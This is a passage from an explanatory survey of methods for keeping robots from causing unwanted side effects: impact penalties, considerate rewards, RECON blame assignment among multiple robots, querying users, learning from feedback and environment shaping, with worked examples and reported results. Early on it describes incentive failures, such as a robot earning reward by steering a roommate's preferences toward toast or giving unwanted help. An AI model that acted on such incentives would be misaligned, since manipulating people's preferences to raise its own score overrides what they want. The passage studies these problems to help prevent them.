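Even a model that starts out right can lead to trouble, for example when the robot gives help that nobody wanted. In the Cookies kitchen, the robot used one step to turn on the oven and saved the next cook two. Suppose the robot believes that the next cook will bake with probability 0.9, and that anyone who doesn't bake will lose 5 points dealing with a hot oven. The expected benefit to others is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.3 points, which is more than the robot's one step, so it turns on the oven. If people actually bake only 20% of the time, the expected effect on them is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 5 = −3.6 points.

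This calculation is only an argument, but Du and colleagues demonstrated unwanted help with the *Lunar Lander* copilot that kept the player from landing. The decreases-only form would prevent the mistake with the oven because it gives the robot no credit for helping the baker.

An agent could also gain reward by changing what other people want. Suppose a roommate is planning a dinner that takes four steps, so their value is −4. If the robot spends one step putting bread on the counter, the roommate decides to have toast instead, which takes one step. If the value function tracks the roommate's current preferences, it rises from −4 to −1. The robot gains 3 points from this change and loses 1 for the step it spent, even though the roommate may have been looking forward to dinner.

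Scoring the evening by the original plan would remove this incentive, but it would also count against the robot when somebody changes their mind and is glad they did. The argument comes from the formula, since the problem can't arise in the experiments by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, where the other agents' goals never change. The closest demonstration, the epistemic kitchen, concerns beliefs. In it, the robot closed a cupboard so that a person wouldn't find the spoiled food. An impact penalty wouldn't reward the robot for tempting the roommate, but it might not discourage this either.

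The third failure comes from people who learn how the robot behaves. Suppose a roommate usually washes a pan after dinner, which takes three steps, and the robot would need two. If the roommate sometimes forgets, a robot with a caring coefficient of 1 washes the pan, because that saves the next cook more effort than the robot spends. The roommate notices and stops washing up. This still saves a step overall, but at a coefficient of 5 the robot would spend up to 15 steps to save the roommate 3, which would give the roommate a reason to leave it harder jobs. A roommate could also act more upset than they are, so that a robot learning from their behaviour overestimates what they lose.

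This argument is also untested, because the method's published experiments keep the other agents' policies fixed. In the Commons Harvest game, one agent in a benevolent group took most of the apples, which is related evidence. But every agent there had the same benevolent reward term, so the result doesn't show a selfish agent exploiting a considerate one.

People could also exploit an impact penalty, for example by putting a vase in a corridor to keep a robot out.

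### Harm that several agents cause together

Two warehouse robots each park a shelf in a narrow corridor, and either shelf alone is enough to keep people out. If one robot had done nothing, the other would still have blocked the corridor. A penalty that compares each robot's action with inaction, while holding the other robot's behaviour fixed, therefore penalises neither robot. Modelling the people who use the corridor also doesn't help, as long as each robot treats the other's behaviour as fixed.

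Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, study teams of robots that do little or no harm alone but cause harm together. They add a central monitor that knows how harmful each joint situation is. The method works as follows:

1. Each robot plans its own task as if it were alone.
2. The monitor calculates the penalty for what the robots would do together.
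3. An algorithm called RECON divides this penalty among the robots according to how much each could have reduced it.
4. Each robot plans again, putting its task first and its share of the penalty second.

For a joint state *s* with penalty $R_N(s)$, robot *i*'s share is

$$B_i(s) = \frac{b_i(s)}{\sum_j b_j(s)}\,R_N(s), \qquad b_i(s) = \frac{1}{2}\left(R_N^* + \epsilon + R_N(s) - \min_{s'} R_N(s')\right)$$

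Here $R_N^*$ is the largest possible penalty, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The minimum is over reachable states that differ only in harmful features under robot *i*'s control, such as the size of its shelf. The robot's location stays the same, because moving the robot would not show how much the shelf's size matters.

Suppose the penalty is 7 with one large shelf in the corridor, 11 with two and 14 with three. Three robots are in the corridor, two with large shelves and one with a small, harmless shelf. Ignoring ε, each robot with a large shelf has a *b* of (14 + 11 − 7) / 2 = 9, and the robot with the small shelf has (14 + 11 − 11) / 2 = 7. Their shares of the penalty of 11 are 3.96, 3.96 and 3.08. The robot with the small shelf receives more than a quarter of the penalty, although it couldn't have reduced it at all.

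This happens because $R_N^*$ gives every robot a starting share. This starting share also solves the problem of the two parked shelves. Neither robot could have unblocked the corridor alone, so their values of *b* are equal and each receives half the penalty.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested RECON in simulations of underwater sampling, a shared kitchen and a warehouse. With half of the robots replanning, it reduced the penalty more than the alternatives did. They also ran two real robots on delivery tasks in a layout where some harm was unavoidable. The table shows how often the robots entered harmful states.

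| Method | Harmful states encountered |
|---|---|
| Each robot plans only its task | 40.33% |
| Charge each robot for the difference it makes | 38.86% |
| Adapted considerate reward | 46.83% |
| RECON, extended to new situations by machine learning | 10.33% |

The considerate reward did worse than no remedy, but this is weak evidence against the method of Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues. The adapted version replaces other agents' expected returns with the part of the joint penalty that remains after subtracting the robot's own share, so no robot is penalised for its own contribution. Rustagi and Saisubramanian attribute the poor result to the reduced penalty making each robot less cautious.

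RECON also doesn't determine what harms people. The monitor must already have the information that blocked corridors are bad, either from its design or from human feedback. Because each robot puts its task first, some harm can remain even after every robot has replanned.

### Asking which effects matter

A robot that isn't sure what people mind could ask them. Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, divide the features of the environment into those the robot knows it may change, those it knows it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The robot leaves the uncertain features alone until the user says otherwise. This reverses the zero-probability error, since the robot treats a feature nobody thought about as off limits instead of harmless.

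Asking about every feature would exhaust the user, so the robot works out which answers could affect its plan. In the paper's example, it has to reach a switch in a building with doors, boxes and a carpet. It finds the best route if it is allowed to change anything, then the best route if the carpet is off limits, and so on. One box and one door never appear on any of these routes, so it doesn't ask about them. In the worst case, the number of planning problems doubles with each relevant feature, but in this example a shortcut in the search ruled out 11 of the 16 combinations of off-limits features.

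If the robot may ask about only a few features, it chooses the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most it could lose by not asking a different one. Suppose crossing the carpet would save 10 steps, opening a door would save 6, and the robot may ask about only one. If it asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off limits and opening the door would have been fine, so it misses a saving of 6 steps. If it asks about the door, it could miss a saving of 10, so it asks about the carpet.

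This assumes that the robot already has an acceptable plan and wants a better one. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020), in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, consider a robot that has no such plan and must find one or establish that none exists. In one example, the robot has two routes. Both require changing feature A, and one also requires changing B, the other C. The user allows changes to A with probability 0.5, and to B and C with probability 0.6 each.

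Asking about A first takes 1.7 questions on average, because half the time the answer rules out both routes at once. Starting with the most likely feature of the most likely route takes 2.24. The optimal order becomes too hard to compute as features are added, so Zhang and colleagues use an approximation that favours questions likely to show either that a route is acceptable or that none is.

Both methods rely on one user to answer on everyone's behalf. The user may not know about a guest's allergy, or may give the robot permission to break a vase that belongs to the neighbour. The robot also needs a full model of how its actions change the environment, and it must describe the features in terms the user understands.

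### Learning from feedback

A robot can learn from people's reactions to what it does instead of asking permission in advance. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022) keep the robot's original task reward and add a separate, learned penalty for side effects. The task takes priority, but the user allows some loss of performance, called *slack*, to reduce harm. If the fastest route takes 20 minutes and the fastest harmless route takes 23, avoiding the harm requires a slack of 3 minutes.

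The experiments compared several kinds of simulated feedback in two settings: pushing a box across a room with rugs, and driving past puddles with pedestrians nearby. Each setting used five 15-by-15 grids. Mild side effects had a penalty of 5 and severe ones had a penalty of 10.

Corrections, where a person stops the robot and shows it a better action, required the fewest examples, but someone has to watch the robot constantly. Asking a person to approve or reject randomly chosen actions greatly reduced harm after about 500 answers. Demonstrations require less supervision, but they didn't always prevent harm, because the robot learns nothing about situations the person didn't demonstrate. The robot also treats any action that differs from the person's as harmful, even if both are fine.

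Feedback can reveal a harm that the designer never considered, but only if the robot can perceive what causes it. When the researchers removed the floor surface from the box-pushing robot's state description, the robot had trouble learning to avoid the rugs because nothing left in the description explained why pushing the box was acceptable in some places and not in others.

The method is also designed for side effects that appear immediately after an action. In the salad example, the person giving feedback would have to realise that the food will spoil later because the fridge was left open. Someone inside a car may not notice or mind that it splashed a pedestrian, so feedback from users alone can omit harm to bystanders.

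Later work tries to reduce the effort for people. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (Anand and Saisubramanian, 2024) lets the robot choose where to ask for feedback and what kind to request. The robot groups similar situations and asks more often in groups where earlier answers contradicted its predictions. It then chooses a format by weighing how much it expects to learn, how much effort the answer takes, and how likely the person is to respond.

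In four simulated settings, this reduced side effects about as well as the alternatives or better, but it sometimes slowed the task considerably. In the vase setting, the average cost of reaching the goal rose from 36 to 63, compared with about 54 for a robot that knew the true penalties.

Anand and Saisubramanian assumed that feedback is immediate and accurate, and they didn't test the method with users. In their 2020 survey, Saisubramanian and colleagues had named biased or delayed feedback as one of the main obstacles to learning from people.

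### Changing the environment instead

People can also prevent side effects by rearranging the room, which Saisubramanian and colleagues (2022) call *environment shaping*. The robot shows a person some of the paths it plans to take, and the person chooses the change that reduces harm the most after subtracting the effort of making it. If breaking a vase has a penalty of 5 and the effort of moving it counts as 1, moving it has a net benefit of 4. The robot then plans again, and the person keeps the change only if it helps and the robot can still do its task.

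The box-pushing experiment covered 24 possible changes to the room, such as moving the vase or covering the rug with a protective sheet. After seeing at most five paths, the simulated designer found a change that prevented the side effects without altering the robot's policy. When it considered only three varied changes, it did about as well with half the evaluations. On a 25-by-15 driving grid, considering every change prevented all the side effects after ten observed paths, while considering just four only reduced them.

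Shaping can work even if the robot can't perceive the rug or learn from feedback. But the user still has to know that the rug or the vase matters to someone, and the change itself may create a new side effect. For example, one of the 24 modifications blocked access to the area around the rug and vase, which could also keep people out. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't account for interference with other agents.

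### Using both remedies at once

The simplest combination adds the auxiliary reward and subtracts the impact penalty. With the earlier numbers, the penalty would make the robot protect the neighbour's vase, and the model would make it disinfect the kitchen for the resident with an allergy, but neither would protect the unexpected guest.

The combination also discourages some helpful actions. If the penalty for an irreversible change is 5 points, the robot won't throw out spoiled food unless doing so benefits others by more than 5 points plus its own effort. If the reference state is the initial state, the penalty may also create an interference incentive.

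Saisubramanian and colleagues came closest to testing a combination. They took an impact penalty based on relative reachability and calculated its deviations using a model of side effects learned from random queries. The penalty performed poorly however many queries the robot made. With a perfect model of side effects, it did much better, sometimes nearly as well as an agent that knew all the harms in advance.

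This tested a model of which effects a user minds and did not estimate other agents' returns. It still suggests a penalty can't serve as a backup if it depends on the same faulty model. To protect the forgotten neighbour, a designer would have to calculate the penalty from the vase's condition rather than from a list of people who care about it.

The querying robot also resembles a combination, since it starts by banning uncertain changes and lifts the ban as it learns what the user accepts. The considerate self-imagination agent mentioned earlier is another. A direct test of the backup idea would remove one person from the model, then compare the harm to that person under the auxiliary reward, the penalty and both together. Saisubramanian and colleagues varied the model's accuracy in their comparison, but they didn't run this test.

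### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | What someone must supply | Main computation or effort | Largest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty | A state description and a reference state | Estimating what the robot can still reach or earn | SafeLife, with billions of states |
| Expected returns of others | Possible value functions and their probabilities | Obtaining the value functions; combining them is easy | Small gridworlds |
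| Asking the user | A full model of the environment and a user who can answer | Up to one planning problem per combination of relevant features | A simulated navigation grid |
| Learning from feedback | Features that predict the harm | Up to 7,000 queries in the 2022 tests | 15-by-15 grids, later an Atari game |
| Environment shaping | Known harms and a list of possible changes | Planning again for each change tried | A 25-by-15 grid |
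| Blame assignment | A penalty for every harmful joint situation | About 4 to 205 minutes for 100 robots | Grids up to 20 by 20, and two real robots |

The computing times for blame assignment are for the basic version of RECON. The adapted considerate reward took between 1 and 121 minutes on the same problems, because each robot treated the others as part of the environment. An impact penalty doesn't require other agents' value functions, but estimating the robot's own abilities can also take a lot of computation, as it did for the exact future-task method.
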